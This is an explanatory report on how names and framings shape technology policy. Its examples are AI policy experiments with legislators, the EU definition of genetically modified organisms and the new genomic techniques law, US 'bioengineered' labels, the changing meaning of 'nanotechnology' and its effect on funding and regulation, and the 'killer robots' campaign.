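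The effects of names may also fade less than those of arguments because people keep hearing the names. A reader can forget an article about the risks of nanotechnology, but later articles will repeat the word "nanotechnology". The gap between survey answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", for example, lasted two decades despite much public argument. However, the two phrases may refer to different things, and none of the nanotechnology experiments tested the effect of hearing a name repeatedly.

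### From public opinion to lawmakers

In the United States, the public appears to have more influence on whether policymakers pay attention to AI than on what they do about it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention to it in general. The public had no special role on AI's ethical implications and had influence only when it discussed AI's economic side. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), he concluded that experts mainly drove the policy agenda and that the public did not seem to shape concrete solutions. A name could therefore change what voters think of AI without changing the contents of a bill.

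*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on how lawmakers respond to messages about AI. In late 2021, the researchers and a nonpartisan AI think tank sent six versions of an email to about 7,300 US state legislators. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one emphasizing economic and geopolitical competition and the other AI's social and ethical implications. The researchers counted clicks on the links and sign-ups and attendance for a webinar.

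*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the paper on the experiment, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the control emails. The difference between the two was not significant. It also didn't matter whether the email emphasized competition or ethics, and Schiff and Schiff say this held regardless of party. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI laws and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

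These percentages are relative to the control group, so a rise from 30 clicks per thousand offices to 40 would count as 33%. Aides may have made some of the clicks. The control email also linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase may have come from offering a more interesting link. Most importantly, clicks measure only attention. A legislator who reads about Robert Williams might propose limits on facial recognition, while one who reads about China might propose funding for research. The experiment did not track what legislators proposed, so equal interest in both frames does not mean the frames would lead to the same laws.

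The political setting may also have changed since 2021. Schiff notes in *How new issues become polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but that later developments have put this in question. If each party now associates particular arguments about AI with the other, the same emails might divide legislators as information about nanotechnology divided the public.

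Some preferences about AI policy seem to depend less on circumstances. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The proposals prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

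People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that prioritized safety than one that prioritized innovation. This preference was about as strong for AI in workplaces as in policing and warfare, and it was significant in every country except China, where the estimate was in the same direction (p = 0.072). Preferences about who should regulate AI, and about whether regulation should be national or international, were about a quarter as large and less consistent. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People in China favored national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favored international regulation.

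The preference for safety is stable across places and uses of AI. A single survey can't show whether it will last, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people gain experience with AI. They did not vary the wording of the options. "Safety" is an attractive word, and some people might choose differently if the same policy were called "restrictions on AI development".

A clear public preference has not produced matching policy everywhere. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the US approach, which emphasizes innovation and leaves much to the market, is the furthest from what people, including Americans, want. One reason may be that people can prefer a policy without caring enough to change their vote over it. If a 12-point preference can coexist with the opposite policy, a shift of a few points caused by a name is unlikely to decide what a legislature does unless the contest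 is already close.

A rough calculation shows how much a framing effect could shrink. Suppose a new name raises support for a bill by five points among people who hear only that name. If half of voters hear it, half of those also hear a rival name that cancels it out, and half of the remaining effect fades before the vote, overall support rises by only about 0.6 points. The fractions are invented, and repeating the name might slow the fading, but any realistic estimate would include similar losses. A change of 0.6 points could decide a close referendum, but legislators would probably not notice it.

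A survey effect is good evidence that a name or frame can change the first impressions of people who know little about a technology. Showing that it changed a law would also require signs that the change in opinion survived the debate and that lawmakers responded to it, for example by making an amendment after seeing a poll. A name that shows no survey effect may still be harmful, since using it in a scope definition can affect what a law covers without changing anyone's opinion.

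## What did the category "genetically modified organism" do to the regulation of crops?

For more than three decades, the European Union's legal definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO) has determined which new crops need a risk assessment and an authorization before anyone can grow or sell them. It is harder to establish whether the words "genetically modified" made the rules stricter than another name would have.

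### Technique or product

The EU's main law on releasing GMOs, Directive 2001/18, replaced a similar one from 1990. *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026), an English High Court judgment on gene-edited crops, quotes the directive's definition of a GMO as an organism whose genes have been changed "in a way that does not occur naturally" by mating or natural recombination. The words "in a way" make the regulation process-based, meaning that it depends on how the change was made, so a plant can be a GMO even if the same change could have arisen naturally.

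A company seeking to sell a GMO crop in the EU must submit a risk assessment and supply a laboratory method for detecting the plant. If the EU authorizes the crop, the company must label it, make it traceable through the supply chain and, normally, monitor its effects after release. National governments can still ban farmers from growing it.

The United States mostly chose product-based regulation. In 1986 the White House decided against a special law for gene technology and divided oversight among agencies that already regulated food, pesticides and plant pests. The Food and Drug Administration judges a food by its characteristics and invites developers to consult it before they sell a new variety. The Environmental Protection Agency gets involved when a plant makes its own pesticide. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) assesses whether a plant could be a pest.

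Technique still mattered at the USDA, because its rules covered crops made with DNA from a plant pest. Many developers used DNA from a bacterium that counts as one, but a developer who used no plant-pest DNA could avoid the rules. In 2016 the department told a researcher at Pennsylvania State University that it would not regulate his gene-edited mushroom, which browned more slowly than ordinary ones.

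### One potato under EU law

Suppose a breeder uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to make a potato resist blight by deleting a few letters from a gene that makes it vulnerable. The potato has no DNA from another species. With enough luck, she could have found the same deletion through mutagenesis, a much older method in which breeders treat plants with radiation or chemicals and grow thousands of them. The Directive counts plants bred by mutagenesis as GMOs but exempts them from its requirements.

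A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups argued that the exemption should not cover newer techniques. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Michal Bobek, read the exemption more broadly. On July 25, 2018, the court ruled that it did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or been mostly developed since 2001. The edited potato therefore needed a full GMO authorization, but a potato bred from irradiated stock with the same deletion did not.

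No laboratory could tell those two potatoes apart. A network of European GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that analytical methods cannot distinguish products with identical DNA, whether they came from nature, conventional breeding or gene editing. Only the legal category separated the two potatoes, and the rule was hard to enforce without a test to tell them apart.

The ruling is strong evidence that a scope definition can determine policy, but weak evidence that the term "GMO" itself can. The judges had to decide how far an exemption for mutagenesis extended, and they would have faced the same question if the Directive had called its subject "organisms altered by technical means".

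### A new name and a new rule

In 2019 EU governments asked the European Commission to study the legal status of "novel genomic techniques". In its 2021 study, the Commission called them "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) and concluded that GMO law was not fit for regulating some plants made with them. The Commission proposed a separate law on July 5, 2023. Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted the law on June 17, 2026. According to the *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the law entered into force on July 16, 2026 but applies only from July 17, 2028. Until then, the potato remains under the full GMO rules.

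The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which adds DNA from the same species or from one that breeders can cross with it. Transgenic plants, which have genes from species they could not cross with, stay under the old law, as do edited animals and microorganisms.

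| | Category 1 (NGT-1) | Category 2 (NGT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Those that meet the limits below and have no excluded trait | All other NGT plants |
| Step before release or sale | Check that the plant meets the criteria | GMO risk assessment and authorization |
| Product label | On seed and other planting material only | GMO label |
| National cultivation bans under GMO law | No | Yes |
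| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

To qualify for NGT-1, a plant has to stay within limits on the size and number of changes:

- In targeted mutagenesis, each change can replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Deletions can be any length. A protein-coding sequence can have at most three of these changes, not counting those in its non-coding parts.
- In cisgenesis, a breeder can insert or substitute a continuous stretch of DNA from the breeding gene pool, or flip or move a stretch of the plant's own DNA. The change must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
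- The plant can have at most 20 changes of all kinds for each set of chromosomes. The cultivated potato usually has four sets, so its limit would be 80.

The blight-resistant potato passes easily. The breeder may have temporarily inserted foreign DNA to make the CRISPR tool work, but this doesn't disqualify the potato if the finished plant contains none of that DNA.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance falls into NGT-2, however small the edit. Parliament asked for these traits to be excluded from NGT-1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, which reproduces Parliament's announcement.

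The law only partly makes the shift described in the same announcement, from how plants were made to their final genetic makeup. It adds a product test to the EU's process-based rules but still regulates some plants by how they were made. An edited herbicide-tolerant potato needs a GMO authorization and a conventionally bred one does not, even though the Regulation acknowledges that growing herbicide-tolerant crops badly can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". The seed labels and the ban in organic farming also depend on technique.

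The new name had almost no legal effect. The Regulation defines an NGT plant as "a genetically modified plant" that a breeder obtained by one of the listed techniques, so the potato is still genetically modified under the law. A separate article exempts NGT-1 plants from GMO rules. NGT-2 plants also have the new name, but they remain under GMO law. If lawmakers had called the two groups "GMO-1" and "GMO-2", each group's obligations would have been the same as they are now.

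The name might still have made the law easier to pass. Officials were using a version of it by 2019, before the Commission proposed anything. But the institutions that popularized the name also wrote the law, and they had other reasons to act, including a court ruling that they could not enforce with laboratory tests. Nobody has tested whether members of Parliament would have voted differently if the law had been called "GMO deregulation".

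### Rival names for the same plants

Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called the techniques "modern breeding tools". Friends of the Earth Europe, an environmental group, called the plants "new GMOs" and wrote of "so-called new genomic techniques". Its statement, published by EUbusiness as *New GMOs* (2026), claims that Parliament excluded the plants from all safety checks and labeling. This claim omits NGT-2 entirely, and also omits the seed labels and general food law that still apply to NGT-1. A reader who knew only the name "new GMOs" could not notice the omission, because the name covers both categories.

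The official name has not displaced the old one in ordinary use. *European Parliament backs new GMO rules* (Mishra, 2026), a trade-press report on the vote, kept "GMO" in its headline. In German, the two sides can share an abbreviation. *EU-Parlament stimmt über Lockerungen für Neue Gentechnik ab* (News.at, 2026), an Austrian news agency report, expands "NGT" as "Neue Gentechnik", or "new genetic engineering", although it also refers to "new genomic methods". It quotes an Austrian member of Parliament saying that the country could continue on its path of "Gentechnikfreiheit", or freedom from genetic engineering. German speakers therefore hear a link between NGTs and older GMOs that English speakers may miss. But Austria opposed GM crops long before this debate, so its politics can't show how much the word contributes to that opposition.

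In England, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 gave a more flattering name, "precision bred organism", to organisms whose genetic changes were made with modern biotechnology but could have resulted from traditional processes. The definition doesn't depend on how precise the technique was. Under the Act, references to GMOs in the main environmental law no longer include these organisms in England.

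The potato could be classed as precision bred in England and as a GMO in Wales. It could even be classed as both within England. As the High Court notes, the official lists of seed varieties still use the EU definition, so they have to identify a precision-bred variety as genetically modified. Each law attaches its own duties to its own definition, so a new name in one law doesn't change the others.

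The regulations that put the Act into practice did not require product labels on precision-bred food. The campaign group Beyond GM, two organic farmers and a food journalist challenged the regulations in court and won on June 4, 2026. According to Farmers Weekly's *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*, the judge found that ministers had wrongly believed the Act gave them no power to require such labels. After the ruling, the law firm Osborne Clarke noted that the court had yet to decide on a remedy.

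Opponents also object to the name. GMWatch's *Review 606*, a campaign newsletter, calls "precision bred organisms" a euphemism. It quotes one of the farmers, Patrick Holden, who writes that people on the street probably couldn't say what a precision-bred organism is, yet eight in ten people in the UK think all GMOs should be labeled. Holden takes this as support for labeling precision-bred food. The figure supports that only if the people who answered counted such food as GMO, and by his own account most of them have probably never considered the question.

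### "Bioengineered" on American food

In the United States, the argument over names was about product labels. Vermont's law, introduced as a bill in 2013, required wording such as "Produced with genetic engineering". In 2016 Congress replaced state rules with a national standard that used the word "bioengineered" instead. Companies could make the disclosure through text, a symbol or a digital link such as a QR code.

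Before finalizing the labeling standard in 2018, the USDA asked the public about four possible statements, all of which used "bioengineered". *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people asked for "GMO" or "genetic engineering" instead, because they knew those terms. The department answered that Congress's language described the technology clearly and accurately. Howell and colleagues suspect that legislators wanted to avoid terms that activists had used against the technology, but they acknowledge that nobody said so.

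The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued over the standard and argued that the unfamiliar word misled shoppers. A federal court in California let the word stand in 2022, and an appeals court agreed in October 2025. But the appeals court sided with the challengers on scope, rejecting the USDA's exclusion of highly refined foods, such as sugar and oil from GM crops, in which tests may find no modified DNA. That ruling affects how many products need a disclosure, but not the word used on them.

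Caputo, Kilders and Lusk point out in *The effect of the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* that the standard leaves out some gene-edited foods. Congress excluded changes that conventional breeding could produce, so the blight-resistant potato would probably need no disclosure, even if people called it a GMO.

### Do the words change what people think?

Howell and colleagues tested the wording of disclosures on 1,325 American grocery shoppers, each of whom imagined a food with one of seven statements on it. Shoppers were most favorable to "Not produced with GMOs", but that statement describes a different food, so it can't be fairly compared with the others. Of the other six, only "Bio-designed" scored above the midpoint of the attitude scale. It scored significantly higher than all four statements that mentioned genetics, but not significantly higher than "Bioengineered".

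In a second experiment, 606 people liked "Designed" better than "Derived from bioengineering", but they found the statement about bioengineering the easiest to understand. It scored 3.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.62 for "Derived from design". A disclosure law is supposed to tell people something about their food, and "design" could describe almost any product.

In *Never use genes*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only a food technology's name in Chinese. In May 2024, they asked 1,217 people about the technology, using one of four names for each person.

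| Name | Support for its use (1–7) | Perceived risk (1–10) | Perceived naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology food | 4.71 | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Transgenic food | 3.86 | 6.39 | 3.54 |
| Genetically modified food | 3.81 | 6.42 | 3.51 |
| Genetic engineering food | 3.92 | 6.16 | 3.55 |

Average support was on the favorable side of the scale with "biotechnology" and just on the unfavorable side with the other names, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The three names that mention genes did not differ significantly from one another, so replacing "genetically modified" with "genetic engineering" would probably change support little. The result is also more directly relevant to policy than the name-only tests of AI, because people said whether they supported using the technology in farming and food production.

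However, "biotechnology" is a broader word than "GMO". The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization includes GMOs and other things in "agricultural biotechnology". Some people who approved of "biotechnology" may have been thinking of fermentation or ordinary plant breeding, so the test has the same weakness as the comparison of "welfare" with "assistance to the poor". The sample was also young and well educated, and about two thirds had a bachelor's degree.

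After labels appeared on real products in Vermont, opposition to genetically engineered food fell by 19% there relative to the rest of the country, which these experiments would not predict. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) found this in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* by comparing surveys from before and after companies began to comply with the state's law in 2016. The labels used "genetic engineering", one of the phrases that shoppers in Howell and colleagues' experiment disliked.

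One explanation is that people worry less about an ingredient when they can see where it is and avoid it. The study can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of disclosure, because Vermont never tried product labels with another word. It also covers only one small state, where other events could have influenced opinion. But it gives a reason to doubt that an unpopular word on a package must make people more hostile to what is inside.

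### Insulin and other explanations

Most people with diabetes who need insulin use a product of genetic engineering. Manufacturers put human genetic sequences into microorganisms, which then produce the hormone (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti 2024, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). This process moves genes between species, unlike the one used to make the blight-resistant potato, yet hardly anyone calls insulin a GMO. Insulin may have avoided the controversy because it wasn't given that name, though the example alone doesn't establish this.

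The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. EU law uses the name for the microorganisms too, in a directive on the contained use of "genetically modified micro-organisms". They stay in factory tanks, whereas crops grow in open fields and can cross with nearby plants. Patients receive a purified hormone instead of an organism, and they need it to live. Any of these differences could explain why people accept it.

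Plants from radiation breeding make a closer comparison. Golden Promise, a barley that Scottish distillers used for decades, came from irradiated seed. It grew in open fields, people consumed products made from it, and it offered them no obvious health benefit. It is a GMO under the Directive, but an exempt one, and nobody calls it a GMO. It never met comparable opposition. This fits the idea that the name matters, but the name is not the only difference, because breeders released Golden Promise in the 1960s, long before the organized campaign against GM crops.

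At least four other factors could explain why Europe regulated GM crops so strictly:

- **Visible benefits.** The first widely grown GM crops tolerated herbicides or killed insects, which helped farmers and seed companies more than shoppers. Those are the same two traits that keep an edited plant out of NGT-1, which suggests that lawmakers were responding to particular uses of the technology as well as to its name.

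- **Food scares.** In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, and shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe later that year. The scare can't have produced the process-based definition, which dates from 1990. It may help to explain why the EU stopped approving new GM crops between 1998 and 2004 and tightened its rules in the meantime.

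- **Trade interests.** European farmers had little to lose from rules that kept out American crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays at the World Trade Organization in 2003. By 2026 European farm groups wanted access to gene editing themselves, and the new Regulation cites the competitiveness of EU agriculture among its aims. A change in interests can explain both the strict rules and their relaxation. The bad reputation of "GMO" can explain only the strict rules.

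- **Trust in regulators.** People who felt that officials had misled them about beef had reason to doubt assurances about soybeans. Distrust would also make a new official name less persuasive, since "precision bred" sounds like a euphemism to anyone who already suspects the government of hiding something.

The United States also suggests that the name had limited influence on regulation. Americans called these crops "GMOs" too, and many disliked the name enough to pay more for food without it. Farmers still planted GM varieties on more than 90% of their corn and soybean land. Campaigners won product labels, but Congress never adopted an authorization system like the EU's.

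## How did "nanotechnology" change its meaning, and what followed for funding and rules?

"Nanotechnology" first meant very precise machining, then building things with molecular machines, and now covers almost any work on structures smaller than about 100 nanometers. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, roughly the width of a small molecule. This change in meaning under one name differs from the dispute over GM crops, in which people argued about what to call the plants while the EU's legal definition stayed much the same. Governments began to spend billions of dollars on nanotechnology during the years when its meaning was changing.

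### Three meanings in 25 years

In 1974, Norio Taniguchi, an engineer at the Tokyo University of Science, used the word "nanotechnology" in the proceedings of a Japanese industrial conference. He meant machining with tolerances finer than a thousand nanometers, according to *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history of US nanotechnology policy.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* but gave it a different meaning. He imagined "assemblers", machines no bigger than a protein that could build almost any object with atomic precision. Some would build copies of themselves, and Drexler warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario people came to call "gray goo". He credited the basic idea to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who had proposed manipulating matter on a tiny scale without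 using the word.

Over the next decade and a half, researchers increasingly applied the word to fine particles, thin fibers, small circuits and ordinary chemistry. In *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*, a 2003 news item, Mark Ratner, who wrote an introductory book on the field, described scientists as "using the name 'nano'" to dress up their research. In the same item, Drexler called the word "little more than a marketing term".

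By then Drexler was using other names for his own idea. He had called it "molecular manufacturing" since the early 1990s, and his supporters also used "molecular nanotechnology". In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, Drexler (2003) also suggested "zettatechnology", because a typical product would contain about 10²¹ designed parts and "zetta-" means 10²¹, but that name never caught on. He accepted that "nanotechnology" now had the broad meaning and saw one advantage in this, which was that nobody could sensibly fear all of nanotechnology if it included recent computer chips.

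### What the US government paid for

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, led the campaign for a federal research program. *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) traces this effort to a 1991 program on nanoparticles that he had proposed based on his own earlier research. In 1999 he and his colleagues defined nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at about 1 to 100 nanometers, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". They proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative to the White House that March, and President Clinton announced it in January 2000. Congress approved about $465 million for the first year, 72% more than the government had spent on such research the year before. By 2023 total funding had reached about $40 billion.

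Defining nanotechnology by size opened the field to chemists, physicists, biologists and electronics engineers, whether or not they were interested in molecular machines. That breadth probably helped in Congress, because the money could go to many fields and many states. McCray contrasts the initiative with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator whose critics said it would benefit one small group of researchers and one state, Texas.

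Keiper (2005) reports in *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* that Ari Requicha, who worked on molecular robotics at the University of Southern California, objected to the definition. Requicha thought the range of 1 to 100 nanometers was too broad, because it included thin films, and too narrow, because it left out the placing of individual atoms.

In December 2003, the US Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the initiative a basis in law and authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years.

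| Agency | Authorized for 2005–2008 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $1,734 million | 47% |
| Department of Energy | $1,459 million | 40% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $307 million | 8% |
| NASA | $154 million | 4% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $25 million | 0.7% |

The act defined nanotechnology as science and technology that will enable people to "understand, measure, manipulate, and manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels", to create things with fundamentally new molecular organization. It did not use the initiative's size range. Drexler's molecular manufacturing fits the act's wording at least as well as products such as stain-resistant trousers do, so the definition did not exclude him from funding.

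Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis in 2010 that no federal research money had gone to molecular manufacturing, not even for basic exploratory experiments. The agencies and their reviewers chose which proposals to fund, and Requicha called the review panels "extremely conservative". The broad meaning of "nanotechnology" may have made it easier to spend the whole budget on other things, but reviewers could have rejected molecular manufacturing under any name if they thought it would not work.

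### The study that Congress rewrote

In May 2003, at the request of Representative David Wu, the House Committee on Science added a study of molecular manufacturing to its version of the bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). By the time Congress passed the act in November, the subject of the study had changed.

| | House committee's bill, May 2003 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
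| Subject of the study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Question | Is it feasible to manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale? | Is molecular self-assembly feasible as a way to do this? |
| Further tasks | Identify barriers, review current research and, if feasible, estimate a date and recommend a research agenda | None |
| Separate safety study | Covers self-replicating machines and the spread of molecular manufacturing, among other topics | Keeps self-replicating machines and drops molecular manufacturing |

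In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as water molecules do when ice crystals form. Chemists had relied on it for years, so Congress was asking whether something already in use was possible. Two industry analysts, Tim Harper and Paul Holister, assumed the drafters had made a mistake. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed in NanoBot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) and argued that people who understood nanotechnology had chosen the wording carefully.

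The evidence favors Lovy. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) quotes a column in which Lovy reported a conversation with Nathan Tinker, a vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group. According to Tinker, the alliance had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House bill's study was "troublesome" and that the government should focus on technologies with market potential in the next 15 years or so. Lovy and Rawstern both opposed the change, but the alliance's head, Mark Modzelewski, did little to contradict them. *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Modzelewski as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". But elsewhere Modzelewski ridiculed the idea that a cabal had removed the study.

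Drexler's separate name for his idea, "molecular manufacturing", may have made the change easier. Drafters could remove the idea from a nanotechnology bill by deleting that phrase, and leave the rest of the program and its budget untouched. They couldn't have done so if he and his supporters had still called it simply "nanotechnology".

The new wording had less effect than either side expected. When the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, held a workshop for the study in February 2005, two federal officials urged its committee to keep to a few narrow subjects. Several members refused, including Alan Goldstein, who said "we can all go home!" if the committee did not look into molecular manufacturing.

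The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found self-assembly feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments for manufacturing complex systems with molecular precision used established science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and it favored funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

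That answered much of what Wu had wanted to know. It did not give a date or a detailed research agenda, but the House bill had asked for those only if the study found molecular manufacturing feasible, and the committee did not reach that conclusion. The House bill also set aside no money to develop the technology. The rewriting shows that an industry group could get a term removed from a statute, but it is weak evidence that Drexler lost his funding because of the removal.

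### Did chemists take over Drexler's word?

Drexler and his supporters believe that other scientists used his idea to win money and then disowned it. Drexler (2004) argues in *Nanotechnology* that the leaders of a "funding coalition" tried to narrow the word to exclude what he calls the Feynman vision, partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers might interfere with research funding. The Foresight Institute makes this argument about Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had championed the initiative. In April 2000 the software engineer Bill Joy warned in *Wired* about self-replicating machines. Smalley argued in *Scientific American* the next year that such machines were impossible, and the institute claims that he did so because Joy's warning threatened government funding.

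If this account is right, it is a clear case of a term being captured, because the word attracted money for one idea and people working on other things received that money. Richard Jones, a British physicist, calls the account misleading at almost every point in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He argues that Feynman's lecture contained a mix of ideas, with no single vision for anyone to hijack, and that Drexler's version was more original than his supporters admit because it drew heavily on the machinery of living cells. Jones also estimates that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and he considers the American quarrel irrelevant in countries such as China, Korea and Japan.

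Jones is probably right about the research. Most of the people the program funded had never worked on assemblers. Roco says the program had a separate origin in nanoparticle science, and although he has an interest in that version, the 1991 nanoparticle program did come first.

McCray concludes that mainstream scientists and officials repackaged parts of Drexler's vision to win support. In 1998, for example, Neal Lane, soon to be Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could change their properties or repair themselves, an idea McCray describes as "straight from Drexler's writings". But supporters also pointed to Japanese spending, the need for a new reason to fund physics and chemistry after the Cold War, and the approaching limits of conventional computer chips. One participant told McCray that lobbying by industry, especially chipmakers, was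 a "critical factor". With so many influences, nobody can say how much of the $465 million was due to Drexler's ideas, much less to the word "nanotechnology".

The claim that fear of "gray goo" drove the change in meaning has less support. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's article influenced the debate in Congress in 2000, and the definition by size predated the article by a year. Public opinion can't have had much influence either, since most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology as late as 2006.

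It is also hard to say whose word "nanotechnology" was. Taniguchi used it 12 years before Drexler's book, and Jones notes that Taniguchi's meaning stayed in use for some time. Drexler had himself changed the word's meaning, though few people outside precision engineering would have noticed.

### Counting particles in the European Union

American officials defined nanotechnology to fund it, while European officials later had to define nanomaterials so that they could regulate them. A substance can behave differently as a very fine powder, so safety tests on a coarse version may not apply.

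In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a common definition of "nanomaterial". It covers any material in which at least 50% of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometers in at least one dimension. The particles can be natural, accidental or manufactured, and the material does not have to be dangerous or have unusual properties.

Counting particles instead of weighing them makes a large difference. Suppose 60% of a powder's particles are spheres 50 nanometers wide, which is within the range, and the other 40% are spheres 200 nanometers wide. The powder is a nanomaterial, but the small spheres make up only about 2% of its weight, since each large sphere has 64 times the volume of a small one. If the proportions were reversed, the powder would not qualify, although the small spheres would still make up about 1% of its weight.

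The Commission revised the definition in June 2022. It kept the 50% threshold but removed an option to set a threshold as low as 1% in special cases. It limited the definition to solid particles and specified that single molecules are not particles. It also dropped the 2011 text's explicit inclusion of fullerenes, the carbon molecules for which Smalley shared his Nobel Prize.

A Commission recommendation is not binding until a law adopts it, and EU laws use different definitions.

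| Area of law | What counts | Duties the law introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (REACH, as amended in 2018) | The 2011 definition, with its 50% threshold | Companies that register a substance must describe its nanoforms and provide safety information on them |
| Cosmetics (2009 regulation) | Intentionally made materials of 1 to 100 nanometers that don't dissolve or break down in the body; no particle-count threshold | For most uses, notify the Commission six months before sale; print "(nano)" after the ingredient's name |
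| Food (2011 and 2015 regulations) | Intentionally produced materials of about 100 nanometers or less; no particle-count threshold | Obtain authorization as a novel food; print "(nano)" after the ingredient's name |

The powder with 40% small spheres would fall outside the chemicals definition, but a manufacturer could not use that percentage to avoid the rules for cosmetics or food. The Commission has tried to bring the 50% threshold into food law. Both it and the European Parliament kept the word "nanomaterial" but disagreed about the threshold. Parliament blocked a first attempt in 2014, partly because it would have exempted additives already on the market from the "(nano)" label, and blocked another revision of the food definition in 2024.

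### Did companies drop "nano"?

Companies had good reason to use the word "nano" while it suggested progress. Apple, for example, began selling a music player called the iPod nano in 2005. The risks of using the word became clear in Germany in March 2006, when about a hundred people reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called "Magic Nano". The manufacturer withdrew the spray, and government scientists then found that it contained no nanoparticles. The name had linked nanotechnology to a danger that came from something else in the can.

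Food companies seem to have become quieter about nanotechnology. In 2010 a committee of Britain's House of Lords criticized the food industry for secrecy about its research and linked this to fear of a public reaction like the one against GM food. In 2018 French inspectors reported finding nanoparticles in many foods and cosmetics without the required "(nano)" label. Some of those companies may have wanted to hide the ingredient, while others may not have measured their particles or may have disagreed about how to measure them. Neither finding shows how many companies stopped using the word, or whether they did so to avoid regulators.

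Dropping the word "nano" would not have freed companies from regulation. EU duties depend on the size of the particles, so removing the word from an advertisement can reduce public attention, but a company has to change the powder itself to avoid the duties.

### What happened to the warnings

Drexler warned about machines that could copy themselves, but most of the people who now worked in "nanotechnology" were not building them. A chemist who made particles for sunscreen could truthfully say that the particles would never devour the planet, and a listener might take this as reassurance about Drexler's machines too. Drexler complained about this kind of confusion in 2003. He wrote that the public's main fears came from the word's earlier meaning, and that researchers naturally wanted to dissociate their work from dangers they did not understand. The later broadening of "alignment" in AI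 has led to similar complaints.

Drexler also changed his emphasis. According to The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs*, he and Chris Phoenix argued in June 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators and that a factory could be "no more mobile than a desktop printer". They hoped to draw attention to more serious dangers, including new weapons, economic disruption and political abuse. The EU's rules on nanomaterials deal with particles that people might inhale, swallow or rub into their skin, and do not address any of these dangers.

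Regulators would have had reason to deal with particles first even if "nanotechnology" had kept Drexler's meaning, because particles were already on sale when the EU wrote its rules and nobody had built an assembler.

His oldest warning did get into American law. The 2003 act asked for a study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The House committee had allowed six years for this study, but the final act moved it up to the first review, due in June 2005. Congress kept this study but removed the one on whether the manufacturing technology behind the machines was possible.

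## Did the name "killer robots" bring a ban on autonomous weapons closer?

Drexler lost control of the word he had popularized, but campaigners against autonomous weapons have kept control of "killer robots" because no arms manufacturer wants the name. It has probably helped them get into the news, but there is little evidence that it changed public opinion, and the United States and Russia still oppose a binding ban. In November 2026, after 13 years of UN meetings on the subject, governments agreed to spend two more years drafting an agreement that may not be binding.

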